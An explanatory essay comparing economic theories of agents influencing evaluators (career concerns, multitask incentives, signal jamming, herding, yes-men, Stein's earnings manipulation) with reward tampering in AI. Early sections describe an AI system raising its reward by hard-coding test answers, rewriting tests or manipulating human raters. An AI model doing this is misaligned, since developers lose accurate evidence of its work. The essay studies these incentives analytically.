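# Influence activities, signal jamming and career concerns compared with reward tampering in AI

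## Agents, evaluators and the signals between them

In economics, a principal is someone who relies on an agent to do work on their behalf. Shareholders rely on a company's managers in this way, clients rely on their lawyers and, on one reading, AI developers rely on the systems they train. The principal usually cannot watch the work closely. An evaluator, which may be the principal, a supervisor or a computer program, uses evidence about the work to set the agent's reward. The agent can therefore gain by doing better work or by changing what the evaluator sees or believes.

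Economists have three main models of how agents influence the people who evaluate them. Career concerns are the incentives agents have because their current performance affects what future employers believe about their ability. Signal jamming is hidden, costly action that changes the evidence in order to change what an observer infers from it. Influence activities are efforts to persuade or please a decision maker for private benefit. AI researchers study a similar problem, reward tampering, in which a system raises its reward by altering the process that produces the reward. When people grade its outputs, a system may also raise its reward through rater manipulation, which means changing what the graders believe or feel without improving the work.

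### Hidden effort

Suppose the owner of a firm hires a programmer to write payroll software. Automated tests run the software on sample inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones. A manager reads the test report, talks to the programmer, looks over some of the code and decides on a bonus. The owner is the principal, the programmer is the agent and the manager is the evaluator. The test report is the signal, the evidence the manager uses to judge the programmer's work.

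Economists call the owner's difficulty moral hazard. *Contract Theory* (2016), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to the economics prize shared by Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström that year, explains that the principal cannot observe the agent's actions, so the agent may take actions that raise the agent's own payoff but lower the total gain from the relationship. Because the owner can see results but not effort, the contract has to pay for results, which depend partly on luck.

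An agent with no fear of risk and enough money could still solve the problem by buying the project, paying the owner a fixed fee and keeping whatever the software earns. Most employees dislike risk and lack the money. For them Holmström (2016), in *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, his prize lecture, derives a compromise. If pay rises by α for each unit of measured output, and a unit of output is worth 1 to the principal, the best choice is

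α = 1 / (1 + rσ²c″)

where r is the agent's aversion to risk, σ² the variance of the luck in the measure, and c″ the rate at which the marginal cost of effort rises. More noise calls for a weaker bonus, because a bonus on a noisy measure loads risk onto the agent.

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) carries three information gaps over from economics to AI: hidden effort, hidden information and non-verifiability. Hidden information means that the principal cannot fully assess the agent's abilities beforehand. Non-verifiability means that both sides can see what happened but cannot prove it to a court or regulator.

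### What a signal reveals

Hidden ability and hidden action come together in one equation for the signal:

y = θ + a + m + ε

Here y is the programmer's test score, θ is their ability, a is their productive effort, m is manipulation and ε is noise, such as which cases the tests happen to cover. The owner benefits from ability and productive effort. Manipulation raises the score without improving the software. *Managerial Incentive Problems* (Holmström, 1999), whose model dates from 1982, used the equation without m.

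The manager wants to learn θ. Before seeing any score, the manager believes θ is normally distributed with mean θ₀ and precision h (one divided by the variance). The noise ε is also normal, with mean zero and precision h_ε. The manager cannot see effort or manipulation, but subtracts the expected amount of each, aᵉ and mᵉ, from the score y to get z = y − aᵉ − mᵉ. If the programmer does what the manager expects, z equals θ + ε.

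Bayes' rule multiplies the prior belief by the likelihood of the observed z. As a function of θ, the product is proportional to

exp{ −½ [ h(θ − θ₀)² + h_ε(z − θ)² ] }

The exponent is quadratic in θ, so the new belief is again normal. Its mean lies at the peak, where h(θ − θ₀) = h_ε(z − θ). Solving for θ gives the manager's new estimate:

θ̂ = θ₀ + φ(z − θ₀), with φ = h_ε / (h + h_ε)

The signal weight φ, which lies between 0 and 1, is the share of a surprise that the evaluator attributes to the agent's ability. It is higher when the evaluator is less certain of that ability and when luck affects the signal less.

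For example, a manager may believe that ability is worth 60 points on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and that luck has a standard deviation of 5. The variances are 100 and 25, so the precisions are h = 0.01 and h_ε = 0.04, and φ = 0.8. The manager expects effort to add 10 points and manipulation to add none. A score of 80 is 10 points better than expected, so the manager raises the estimate of ability by 8 points, to 68, and attributes the other 2 to luck. The precision of the manager's belief is now 0.05, the sum of the two earlier precisions. If ability does not change before the next evaluation, φ falls to 0.04/0.09, or about 0.44.

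*Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"* (Heinsalu, 2018), which corrects some algebra in Holmström's paper but leaves its results qualitatively the same, states that one extra unit of effort raises the market's average belief about ability by φ. The same must hold for manipulation, since a and m enter the sum in the same way. In the first round, five points of unexpected manipulation would raise the manager's estimate by four points, just as five points of unexpected work would, so the agent has reason to use whichever is easier.

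Noise weakens the incentive here too, but for a different reason than in the bonus formula. Holmström's manager is indifferent to risk, but a noisy signal still discourages effort because employers learn little from it and so respond little to it. An evaluator who correctly foresees the agent's effort subtracts it from the score and is not misled by it. The agent still has to make the effort, because a lower score would be taken as a sign of lower ability.

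### Four things an agent can do

The equation lumps together actions that call for different theories. The programmer can do any of the following.

1. Produce. The programmer writes software that calculates pay correctly, and the score rises because the software is better.
2. Shift effort towards what the evaluator measures. The programmer perfects the calculations that the tests cover and neglects security and documentation, which they do not.
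3. Alter the signal. The programmer writes code that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers, or edits the report before the manager opens it.
4. Alter the evaluator or the rule. The programmer rewrites the tests, persuades the manager that only the easy ones matter, or flatters the manager before the bonus round.

Reward gaming and tampering can be hard to tell apart. Reward gaming means exploiting flaws in a reward rule that the agent leaves unchanged. AI researchers tend to put code that recognises the test inputs in this category, because it doesn't alter the tests themselves, and use the word tampering for an edited report or rewritten tests. Both look like ability to a manager who reads only the score.

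Teaching provides real cases of both shifted effort and altered signals. In a field experiment by Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, cited by the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, teachers whose pay depended on test scores spent more time preparing pupils for the test but showed little sign of teaching the subject more or better. In Atlanta, Holmström recounts, investigators found cheating on a 2009 competency test in 44 of 56 schools. They found 178 teachers and principals guilty of correcting pupils' answers. Unlike test preparation, which gave pupils at least some practice, correcting their answers taught them nothing.

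### Effort in the wrong place

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) presents the standard model of shifted effort. The agent divides effort among several tasks, each of value to the principal. The signals are a fixed function of these efforts plus noise, and pay is linear in the signals. Time spent on one task makes time on the others more burdensome for the agent.

Let the programmer have two tasks, passing tests (task 1) and keeping the code secure (task 2), and suppose that nobody can measure security at all. Where the programmer does some of both, the best bonus on test results is

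α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the owner of a little more effort on each task, and the C terms describe how the programmer's marginal costs respond to effort. Each extra unit of effort on the tests draws C₁₂/C₂₂ units away from security, so the numerator is the owner's gain from the extra test effort minus the loss from reduced security effort. If the gain and loss are equal, the best bonus is zero, however accurate the tests are.

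In Holmström and Milgrom's example of a home-repair contractor, attention to detail is indispensable but can't be measured, while finishing on time is easy to measure. If the contractor finds an hour of either task equally burdensome, any reward for punctuality leads him to put all his effort into finishing on time, and the job becomes worthless to the homeowner. A fixed payment is therefore best, even for a contractor who does not mind risk. This result depends on an explicit assumption that people will do some work without a bonus, and will divide it as the principal asks when they are otherwise indifferent. Without that willingness, a fixed payment would produce no work.

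There is decent evidence that agents behave as the model predicts. In a field experiment in Chinese factories, Hong and colleagues found that piece-rate bonuses raised output and lowered quality. Evidence on contracts is harder to find, but Slade's 1996 study of service stations fits the theory. Oil companies tied station operators' pay more closely to petrol sales where the station also repaired cars than where it ran a shop. Repair work competes with selling petrol, whereas a shop brings in petrol customers.

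George Baker's 1992 model isolates a related problem, in which the performance measure is somewhat misaligned with the principal's goal. Holmström gives a simple version in which the measure is x = e₁ + e₂, but the principal values only e₁. Each kind of effort costs the agent half its square, so a bonus of α per unit of x leads the agent to supply α units of each. The total gain is α, the value of the useful work, minus α², the cost of both efforts. A bonus of 1 produces the ideal amount of useful work, but the cost of the useless effort reduces the total gain to zero. The best bonus is one half, which yields a gain of one quarter, compared with one half if the useless activity did not exist. This loss occurs without any randomness or risk aversion in the model.

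Holmström calls e₂ "manipulation" and applies the idea to the bank Wells Fargo, where managers under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts without their customers' knowledge. Holmström and Milgrom also say their framework can include the manipulation of accounting figures. Multitask models can therefore represent a faked signal by treating faking as one more task, with a known and fixed effect on the measure.

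The measure stays intact in that sense, which is why altering the signal and altering the evaluator need their own theories. In a multitask model, the principal fixes the pay formula in advance, and nobody later judges how much of the score reflects skill. A manager who does make that judgement will discount the score for the trickery they expect. The programmer's incentive then depends on φ, which comes from the manager's reasoning rather than the owner's choice. Nobody in the multitask model can lobby for a different formula either, so a theory of persuasion and flattery has to include someone who still has a decision to make.

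### Reward in place of pay

Many AI systems learn by reinforcement learning. The system produces an output, such as a piece of code, and a scoring procedure assigns it a number, called the reward. A training algorithm then adjusts the system's internal parameters to make outputs with high rewards more likely. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) distinguishes the true reward, which represents what the designer prefers, from the proxy reward, which the system optimises. In one of its examples, similar to that of the payroll programmer, a coding agent maintains a company's software, and its proxy reward is the number of unit tests that the code passes.

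Tests cannot score everything developers care about, such as whether an explanation is helpful. For such qualities, developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of outputs and choose the better one. Developers then train a neural network, called the reward model, on these choices to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer, and they derive a score from its predictions. The reward model scores far more outputs than the human raters could read, and the system trains on those scores. An AI programmer may therefore be evaluated by tests, human raters and a reward model, and errors in the raters' judgement can pass through the reward model into the system.

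A bonus appeals to the programmer's existing wish for money, whereas reward in training shapes the AI system itself. LaCroix considers this the main difference between the two cases, because human agents bring their own interests while an AI system's objectives come from its programming. In this account, a conflict arises because developers cannot specify the objective completely and correctly.

### Why the rules have gaps

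Economists call a contract incomplete when it doesn't specify in advance what should happen in every circumstance, and real contracts are well short of complete. An owner who could specify what counts as good payroll software in every circumstance would have little need of a manager's judgement. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences says contracts are incomplete because performance may be hard to measure afterwards, hard to describe beforehand in enough detail, or impossible for a judge to verify. A research contract can have all three problems, since nobody can specify an invention before someone has made it. Hart starts from this incompleteness and studies who should have the right to decide matters the contract doesn't settle.

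Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply the idea of incomplete contracts to reward functions. They regard reward functions as unavoidably misspecified, just as human contracts are usually incomplete. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) explains that a complete specification for a language model would need a correct reward for every possible pair of input and output. Designers cannot list all the situations the model will meet, and even for those they can list, they would have to turn complex human values into numbers.

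Marklund and colleagues argue that the amount of information a designer supplies about their preferences, through choices between outputs or otherwise, limits how closely a proxy reward can match those preferences. They prove that under certain conditions a very capable system with a fixed, outcome-based objective needs an impractically large number of bits of this information to be safe. They also note that most known cases of reward hacking, or exploiting loopholes in an objective, have been benign.

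One of the economists' reasons matters less in training, because a developer can enforce any reward that a computer can calculate without having to convince a judge. Good work is still hard to describe in advance and to measure afterwards, so developers, much like firms, rely on someone's judgement of the evidence. Holmström's 1982 model takes the extreme case, in which no contract ties pay to output. Employers pay each period's wage in advance, and a manager's work today affects future income only through what employers infer about θ.

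## Career concerns, or working to impress future employers

Holmström wrote the 1982 paper to test an optimistic idea from Fama's *Agency Problems and the Theory of the Firm* (1980), that the job market does much to discipline managers. Professional managers run most large corporations on behalf of shareholders, and economists had long asked what stops them from slacking or spending the firm's money on their own comfort. Fama argued that a manager, like the coach of a sports team, may lose nothing this year when the team does badly, but future employers will still treat the result as evidence of the manager's talent and set pay accordingly.

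### Fama's claim

Fama gave three conditions under which the pressure to impress future employers fully solves the incentive problem. First, the manager's talent and taste for slacking must be uncertain and liable to change, so that employers have to keep inferring them from performance. Second, employers must use this evidence rationally. Third, changes in future pay must be large enough to cancel whatever the manager gains by slacking. Fama admitted that the third condition, stated this generally, amounts to assuming the desired result, so he built an example in which it holds.

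In the example, a manager's expected output drifts randomly from year to year, and luck moves actual output above or below it. Interest rates are zero, and each year's wage equals the output that employers expect. Suppose the signal weight φ is 0.5, so employers attribute half of any surprise to a lasting change in the manager. If the manager slacks and produces one unit less than expected, next year's wage falls by 0.5. The next two wages are lower by 0.25 and 0.125, and the losses keep shrinking because each new result replaces part of the employers' old estimate. The losses add up to exactly one unit, as they would for any φ above zero, so the manager bears the full cost of slacking and has no reason to do it.

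Repayment takes time, however, so a manager may retire before completing it. The problem is worst when luck has a large effect on output, because employers then revise wages slowly. Fama also saw that reputation could create too strong an incentive. For example, young economists can easily imagine an article adding more to their future earnings than it is worth to the publisher.

### The effort employers expect

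In Holmström's model, where y = θ + a + ε, managers know no more about their own ability θ than employers do. Employers compete for managers, so each year they pay in advance what they expect the manager to produce:

wage = current estimate of θ + expected effort

The manager wants high wages but dislikes effort, which lowers the manager's utility by g(a). A wage one year from now is worth β times as much as a wage today, where β lies between 0 and 1. Because this year's wage is already paid, the manager works only to raise later wages.

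Extra effort looks like ability to employers, so one more unit of effort raises next year's estimate of the manager's ability, and therefore next year's wage, by φ. This gain is the same however much effort employers expect and however highly they already rate the manager. The manager works up to the point where the marginal cost of effort, g′(a), equals the discounted gain in later wages. Employers can do the same calculation, so they predict the manager's effort correctly, subtract it from output, and estimate ability as accurately as if they had observed the effort.

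Holmström writes that the manager "cannot fool the market", but the manager still has to keep trying. The payroll programmer's employers expected 60 points from ability and 10 from effort, and φ was 0.8. If the programmer made no effort and scored 60, employers would blame most of the shortfall on ability and lower their estimate by 8 points, to 52. Working harder than expected would raise the estimate, but in equilibrium the higher wages would not be worth the extra effort. Holmström compares this to a rat race. Hermalin and Weisbach (2017), in *Assessing Managerial Ability*, compare the manager to Lewis Carroll's Red Queen, who must run as fast as possible just to stay still.

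### Why effort fades

Suppose first that ability never changes. After n years, the employers' estimate is a weighted average of their original belief and n results, and each result has a weight of h_ε/(h + n·h_ε). As before, h is the precision of the original belief and h_ε that of a single result. Effort in year t affects the wage in every later year s, and that wage rests on s − 1 results. The manager's best effort therefore satisfies

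g′(a_t) = Σ β^(s−t) · h_ε / (h + (s−1)h_ε), summed over every year s after t

For the programmer, h is 0.01 and h_ε is 0.04. An extra point of effort in the first year raises the next three wages by 0.80, 0.44 and 0.31 points. In the fifth year, an extra point of effort raises the next wage by only 0.19 points, because employers have already seen four results. As employers become nearly certain of the programmer's ability, the reward for effort shrinks towards zero.

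Holmström's printed version of this formula starts the sum in year t, which includes an effect on a wage the employer has already paid. Heinsalu corrects it to start one year later. The correction changes the size of the incentive but not its decline over time.

Hermalin and Weisbach work out a case with a ten-year career, a β of 0.9, and an original belief as precise as one year's result. An extra unit of effort is worth 1 to the firm, so effort is efficient when g′(a) = 1. In the first year, however, an extra unit is worth about 1.35 to the manager, who therefore works too hard. That value falls to about 1.00 in the second year, 0.49 in the fifth and 0.09 in the ninth, and it is zero in the tenth. It falls partly because employers have less to learn and partly because the manager has fewer years left to benefit. Career concerns don't motivate an agent without a future employer, such as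 a manager about to retire or an AI system whose record no later user will see.

### When ability keeps changing

Fama had assumed that talent changes, and Holmström adds this to the model by letting θ move up or down by a random amount each year. Employers still learn from each result, but what they learned earlier becomes less accurate as θ changes, so the precision of their belief settles at a constant level.

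Let μ be the weight that employers give to their old belief, so that μ = 1 − φ. Let r now stand for the variance of the yearly change in ability divided by the variance of luck. Bayes' rule makes the next year's weight equal to 1/(2 + r − μ). The weight stops changing when it equals its own successor, which gives

μ* = 1 + r/2 − √(r²/4 + r)

An extra unit of effort raises the next estimate by 1 − μ*, and a fraction μ* of that rise survives each later update. The discounted gains are β(1 − μ*), then β²(1 − μ*)μ*, and so on. Adding them up gives Holmström's condition for steady effort a*:

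β(1 − μ*) / (1 − βμ*) = g′(a*)

If r = 0.5, the formula for μ* gives 1.25 − 0.75 = 0.5. With β = 0.9, the condition then gives g′(a*) = 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82, compared with an efficient level of 1. If g(a) = a²/2, this shortfall leaves the total gain only about 3 per cent below its maximum. The incentive is much weaker when ability barely changes. With r = 0.01, employers put a weight of 0.90 on what they already believe, and g′(a*) falls to 0.46.

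As β approaches 1, the left side approaches 1 whatever the value of μ*, and Fama's conclusion holds. Holmström therefore confirmed it only for a manager who is perfectly patient and indifferent to risk, whose ability keeps changing, and whose output is the sum of ability, effort and luck. Impatience alone is enough to push steady effort below the efficient level.

Heinsalu confirms that the steady-state condition is correct as printed, although the general formula just before it has an extra factor of μ. That formula would have given 0.41 in the example instead of 0.82. Heinsalu also shows that the case β = 1 is not well defined, because the manager's lifetime total is then infinite. The condition still has a finite solution, which one can adopt as the manager's choice.

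### Useful and useless effort

Career concerns help a principal when the hidden effort is work the principal wants. In Holmström's model, managers work even without a bonus, and a firm can add one as the career incentive fades. But the incentive doesn't depend on the effort being useful. Holmström points out that students would work hard for good grades even if studying had no productive value. Manipulation that produced nothing would earn the same return for each point it added.

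This weakens one remedy from the multitask model, which was to drop the bonus on a measure that draws effort away from more important work. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, consider a school that tests its pupils but doesn't pay teachers for the scores. Teachers may still teach to the test, since good scores suggest talent and can lead to a raise or a different class. In one version of their model, the principal and the job market also see informal evidence of quality that nobody could prove in court. If this evidence reflects what the principal values, career concerns encourage useful work and the principal can reduce the bonus. If it doesn't, the principal must keep the bonus high to draw the agent's attention away from that evidence.

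The size of the incentive can also be wrong. Firms tend to give their largest jobs to the managers they rate most highly, so pay may rise more than proportionally with perceived ability. Holmström shows that the reward for looking able can then exceed the value of the extra output, which leads to overwork for a reason unrelated to age.

### Avoiding tests of ability

Managers choose projects as well as how hard to work, and a project's outcome is evidence about the manager who chose it. Suppose everyone thinks a manager has a 50 per cent chance of being talented. A proposed project has a 90 per cent chance of success under a talented manager and a 30 per cent chance under an untalented one. By Bayes' rule, success would raise the estimated chance of talent to 75 per cent, and failure would cut it to 12.5 per cent. The project has a 60 per cent chance of success overall, so the average of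 the two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, is still 50 per cent.

If pay is proportional to the estimate of the manager's ability, taking on the project makes the manager's future pay riskier without raising it on average. A manager who dislikes risk would rather tell the firm that there was nothing worth investing in, however profitable the project would be, and in Holmström's model the firm cannot disprove it.

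In Hermalin and Weisbach's variant, the manager must choose a project, and the market can see how risky each one is. The variance of the market's next estimate of ability equals φ times the variance of its current belief. For the programmer, whose ability had a variance of 100, a project with a luck variance of 25 gives a φ of 0.8 and an estimate with a variance of 80. A project with a luck variance of 400 gives a φ of 0.2 and an estimate with a variance of 20. The cautious manager therefore picks the project that depends most on luck, because its outcome reveals the least about ability.

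Even a manager who is indifferent to risk may refuse to invest when the evidence for a project is private. In another of Holmström's examples, a project gains or loses 1. An untalented manager succeeds half the time, while a talented one succeeds with probability s, which only the manager knows. The firm wants an investment whenever s is above one half. If the market assumes that managers follow this rule, it gives an investing manager credit for an average s of three quarters. With an initial 50 per cent chance of talent, success raises the estimate to 60 per cent and failure lowers it to 33 per cent. A manager whose s is barely above one half expects to end up at about 47 per cent, and so does better by not investing. Only managers with stronger evidence invest, so the market expects more of those who do, which makes failure more damaging and deters more of them, until none invest.

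Holmström noted that the problem may be milder in practice, for instance if managers know their own talent and take risks to prove it. Managers' choices also depend on whether they can leave the industry. *Career Concerns, Short Termism, and Real Options*, a study of US mutual funds, finds that short-term strategies are especially attractive to new fund managers because they reveal skill sooner. Those who turn out to be unskilled can limit their losses by leaving.

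### Following others and agreeing with the boss

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, show that managers may also protect their reputations by imitating other managers' investments and ignoring substantial private information. In their model, two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Each gets a private signal about whether the investment is good, but the signal is informative only if the manager is talented. Employers then see both decisions and the outcome. Scharfstein and Stein assume that talented managers tend to make the same mistakes, so disagreement between the two suggests that neither is very able. The second manager avoids that suspicion by following the first.

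In a comment on the paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) show that herding generally does not depend on these shared mistakes, although Scharfstein and Stein believed it did. In the symmetric version of the model, shared mistakes are necessary for herding only if the investment is initially exactly as likely to be good as bad.

A hypothetical example shows why. Half of all managers are talented. Their research is right 80 per cent of the time and other managers' research is right half the time, so research is right 65 per cent of the time on average. A project has a 60 per cent chance of being good. A good project earns 1 and a bad one loses 2. The first manager's research is favourable, which raises the chance that the project is good to about 74 per cent, and the manager invests. The second manager's research is unfavourable. The two findings cancel out, so the chance returns to 60 per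 cent, and the firm would lose 0.2 on average by investing again.

Suppose the market took the second decision as an honest report of the manager's research. It would raise its estimate of talent from 50 to 62 per cent if the report matched the outcome, and lower it to 29 per cent if it did not. Investing has a 60 per cent chance of matching the outcome, so a manager who cares only about reputation would invest regardless of what the research showed. As a result, the manager does not report honestly, the firm makes a losing investment, and the market learns nothing about the second manager from the decision.

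Employees can conform to a superior's opinion for a similar reason. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, studies firms that rely on a supervisor's subjective evaluation, so the reward comes from the present boss rather than a future employer. The blog post *Why Yes Men* explains the set-up. A boss wants to know some number, such as the best value for a design parameter, and has a rough estimate. An employee can get a better estimate by working harder. If no one will ever learn the true number, the boss can judge the employee's work only by comparing the employee's estimate with their own.

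An employee with no idea what the boss thinks can do no better than report honestly, since the truth is the best guide to the boss's estimate. Once the employee picks up a hint of the boss's opinion, leaning towards it becomes the better strategy. The report then repeats some of what the boss already believed, and the boss loses part of the independent information the employee was supposed to supply.

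In Prendergast's model, employees conform because the firm rewards agreement to make them work. A stronger reward leads them to do more research but report less honestly, so a firm may do best to drop incentive pay. Prendergast finds that the losses occur even when workers are indifferent to risk, and that firms are likely to respond by making more decisions at the top.

### Evidence from executives and fund managers

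Researchers can't test Holmström's effort formula directly. Hermalin and Weisbach explain that researchers would need to know the manager's discount rate, the retirement date, and the variances of ability and luck, and would still have no measure of effort. Most studies instead test secondary predictions about pay, dismissal or investment choices.

The theory predicts that firms will tie pay more closely to performance as workers approach retirement, to make up for weaker career incentives. Gibbons and Murphy (1992) examined the pay of chief executives at large US corporations and found that salary and bonus responded more to performance near the end of a career. The result fits the theory, but Hermalin and Weisbach point out that successful executives also gain power over their boards and may use it to obtain more pay.

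Pay also seems to respond to performance with a long delay, as the model implies. Boschen and Smith (1995) found that a good year raised a chief executive's pay for the next four to five years, with a total effect roughly ten times the immediate one. Other evidence fits the model less well. Taylor (2013) estimated that chief executives capture about half of the increase in firm value that follows good news about their ability, but are almost completely insured against bad news. In Holmström's model wages fall as readily as they rise, so it probably overstates how much a bad year hurts an executive who keeps the job.

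The best measurements of the career incentive come from investment funds, where managers earn fees on the money they manage and good results attract more of it. Chung and colleagues (2012) studied private equity funds, and Lim and colleagues (2016) studied hedge funds. Both teams estimated how much new money followed good performance and calculated the present value of the fees on that money. They compared this indirect reward with the managers' direct reward, which is a share of the profits, typically 20 per cent, plus the return on their own stake in the fund.

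Hermalin and Weisbach report that the indirect reward was 0.63 times the direct one in private equity and 3.03 times in hedge funds. An extra dollar earned for investors brought hedge fund managers about 66 cents in future income, and private equity managers 29 cents. The ratio was 5.51 for new hedge funds and 3.33 for three-year-old ones. In private equity, it fell from 0.47 for a firm's second fund to 0.32 for its third. One would expect this pattern if investors learn most from a manager's early results. The figures measure how much managers stand to gain from looking skilled, not whether they respond by working harder, copying their rivals or doing nothing.

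In *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*, Chevalier and Ellison (1998) used data from 1992 to 1994 and found that young managers' jobs depended more on recent performance than older managers' did, which is consistent with employers still learning about the young. Younger managers also held more conventional portfolios and took less unsystematic risk, which comes from betting on particular companies rather than the whole market. Chevalier and Ellison attribute this caution to the threat of dismissal. The results are decent evidence that managers herd and avoid risks that would reveal their ability, although inexperience could also lead young managers to stay close to what others hold.

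Dismissals are hard to interpret. A board that fires a chief executive after poor results may have concluded that the executive lacks ability, or it may be carrying out a threat meant to discourage slacking. Hermalin and Weisbach see no clear way to test which explanation is right. The stock market's reaction doesn't reveal the reason either, because a dismissal can also disclose bad news that only the board knew, or show investors that the board is willing to be strict.

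Fama's condition that employers use evidence rationally is also open to doubt. *Performance Isn't Everything* (Barber, Scherbina and Schlusche, 2014) found that mutual fund managers' careers depended mostly on returns and on flows of money into their funds. But all else equal, women were less likely than men to be promoted and had shorter tenures. The difference was greater for women who co-managed funds, where employers have to guess each manager's contribution to the results.

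## Signal jamming, or manipulation the evaluator already expects

Holmström's managers have to work hard because employers already expect them to, and an agent can be under the same pressure to manipulate. If the payroll programmer's manager expects stored test answers to add five points to the score, a programmer who doesn't cheat looks five points worse than expected. The programmer therefore has a reason to cheat even though the manager takes cheating into account.

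This is signal jamming, a hidden, costly action that shifts a signal to change an observer's inference. The name is a little misleading because radio jamming drowns out a broadcast with noise. Random noise lowers the signal weight φ, but manipulation of a known size leaves φ unchanged because the evaluator can subtract it.

Signal jamming also differs from lying because it need not involve a false statement. A sceptical listener can ignore a lie if the speaker loses nothing by telling it. But a company that skips maintenance to raise this year's profit really has saved the money, and its accounts can be accurate.

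Signalling works in nearly the opposite way. The sender knows its own quality and takes an action that a worse sender would not find worthwhile. A capable programmer might pass a hard certification exam, and an employer who sees the certificate learns something true about the programmer's ability. In the standard models of signal jamming, the agent knows no more about its quality than the observer does and hides the action, so the observer learns nothing from it.

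### Price cuts that mislead a rival

In Fudenberg and Tirole's *A "Signal-Jamming" Theory of Predation* (1986), the manipulator is an established firm and the observer is a new competitor. The competitor doesn't know how profitable it will be in the future, so it uses its current profit to decide whether to stay in the market. The established firm therefore has a reason to engage in predation, which means giving up some of its own profit to lower the competitor's and drive it out.

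In earlier reputation theories of predation, a firm cuts prices to show rivals something about itself, such as that it is tough or has low costs. Fudenberg and Tirole instead assume that the entrant already knows everything relevant about the established firm, and that the only uncertainty is about the entrant's own prospects.

Suppose a new bakery expects to earn $20,000 in a normal year but is unsure of this, so it gives its first year's result a weight of 0.5 when it updates the estimate. It will close if the estimate falls below zero. The established bakery secretly gives discounts that cost the new bakery $30,000. The new bakery expects this and adds $30,000 back to its result. If it loses $60,000 in the first year, it calculates that it would have lost $30,000 without the discounts. Its estimate of a normal year falls to minus $5,000, and it closes.

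If the established bakery had kept its prices up, the newcomer would have lost only $30,000. It would still have added $30,000 back, reached an estimate of $10,000 and stayed open. The discounts are therefore worth giving once the newcomer expects them. But if both sides could have been sure there would be no discounts, the newcomer would have taken its $30,000 loss at face value and closed anyway. In this simple version, the discounts cost the established bakery money without changing the newcomer's decision, although customers benefit from the lower prices.

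*Signal Jamming in Repeated Games* tested a version of this story in the laboratory. Entrants didn't know the level of demand and couldn't see the established firm's actions, only their own profits. When demand was high, the established firm could set a predatory price so that the entrant made a loss and left. Across three treatments, jamming increased with the weight given to the future, as the theory predicts. But entrants also stayed out by mistake when nobody had jammed their signal, so they weren't correcting for jamming as accurately as the theory assumes.

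Low prices alone are poor evidence of jamming. *A Dynamic Model of Predation* (Rey, Spiegel and Stahl, 2025) examines when predation is feasible and profitable under complete information, where the entrant has nothing to misread.

### Borrowing from next year's earnings

The best-known model of signal jamming concerns company managers and the stock market. In *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, Stein (1989) showed that managers may damage the firm to raise its share price even when investors interpret its earnings correctly. This was a counterexample to Michael Jensen's 1986 argument that managers who care about their share price will not sacrifice the long term, because an efficient market would not reward them for it.

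Without manipulation, a firm in Stein's model would report its natural earnings:

eⁿ_t = z_t + v_t

The lasting part, z_t, drifts up or down at random from year to year, and v_t is luck that affects one year only. Neither managers nor investors can see the two parts separately. Managers can add b_t to this year's earnings at the expense of next year's, so the firm actually reports

e_t = eⁿ_t + b_t − c(b_{t−1})

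where c(b) is the cost, one year later, of having borrowed b. Nobody takes out a loan here. Managers "borrow" by serving clients less well, or by charging high prices that drive customers away later. If r is the yearly discount rate, the first dollar borrowed costs 1 + r dollars next year, which is neither a gain nor a loss. Each further dollar costs more, so the firm is worth most when managers borrow nothing.

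Stein crucially assumes that investors cannot see the borrowing. They would notice if a firm cancelled a new factory, but would find it much harder to separate a temporary investment in client service from ordinary running costs.

The firm pays out all its earnings as dividends. Each year managers sell a fraction π of their shares at the market price and keep the rest. π can also stand for the chance that a takeover forces them to sell. Investors forecast future earnings from past ones, just as Holmström's employers do when ability keeps changing, so they give the latest result a constant weight φ.

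One more dollar of borrowing adds a dollar to this year's dividend. It also raises investors' forecast for every later year by φ, which adds φ/r to the value of the shares, and managers collect a fraction π of that. Next year earnings fall by c′(b), and managers bear this loss on the shares they have kept. They borrow until the gain equals the loss:

1 + πφ/r = (1 − π)c′(b) / (1 + r)

Rearranging gives Stein's condition:

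c′(b) = [(1 + r)/(1 − π)] · [1 + πφ/r]

If managers never sell, π is zero, so c′(b) equals 1 + r and they borrow nothing. They borrow too much whenever π is positive. The condition doesn't include the amount investors expect managers to borrow, so investors' suspicion doesn't discourage managers from borrowing.

### What the manipulation costs

If the discount rate is 10 per cent, φ is 0.5 and managers sell 4 per cent of their shares each year, the condition gives c′(b) = (1.1/0.96) × 1.2 = 1.375. Shareholders want the firm to make any investment that returns more than 10 per cent, but managers skip hidden investments that return less than 37.5 per cent.

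Suppose c(b) = 1.1b + b²/80, with amounts in millions of dollars. Managers then borrow $11 million a year, which costs the firm $13.6 million the year after. Once the practice is established, reported earnings are $2.6 million a year below their natural level, because the firm is always repaying last year's borrowing. Investors know this and add the $2.6 million back, so they estimate natural earnings correctly, but each year's borrowing still destroys about $1.4 million of value.

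If a manager who owns 1 per cent of the firm decides not to borrow this year, earnings come in $11 million lower than investors expected. Investors then cut their forecast by $5.5 million a year, and the firm's market value falls by $55 million. The manager loses $110,000 in dividends and $22,000 on the shares sold. Higher earnings next year bring back only about $119,000 in present value.

Stein compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would be better off if managers never borrowed and investors never suspected them of it. But if investors trusted managers, the first dollar of borrowing would be worth $1.20 to managers and cost them 96 cents, so managers would borrow and the trust could not last.

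The problem is worse when current earnings are a good predictor of future ones. In the example, if investors almost ignored a start-up's current earnings, the cutoff below which its managers would skip hidden investments would be a return of about 15 per cent, rather than 37.5 per cent. Stein uses this to answer Jensen's argument that investors can't be discouraging long-term investment if they pay high prices for loss-making biotechnology companies. Those investors are ignoring current earnings because the earnings are uninformative. A mature company may face much more pressure.

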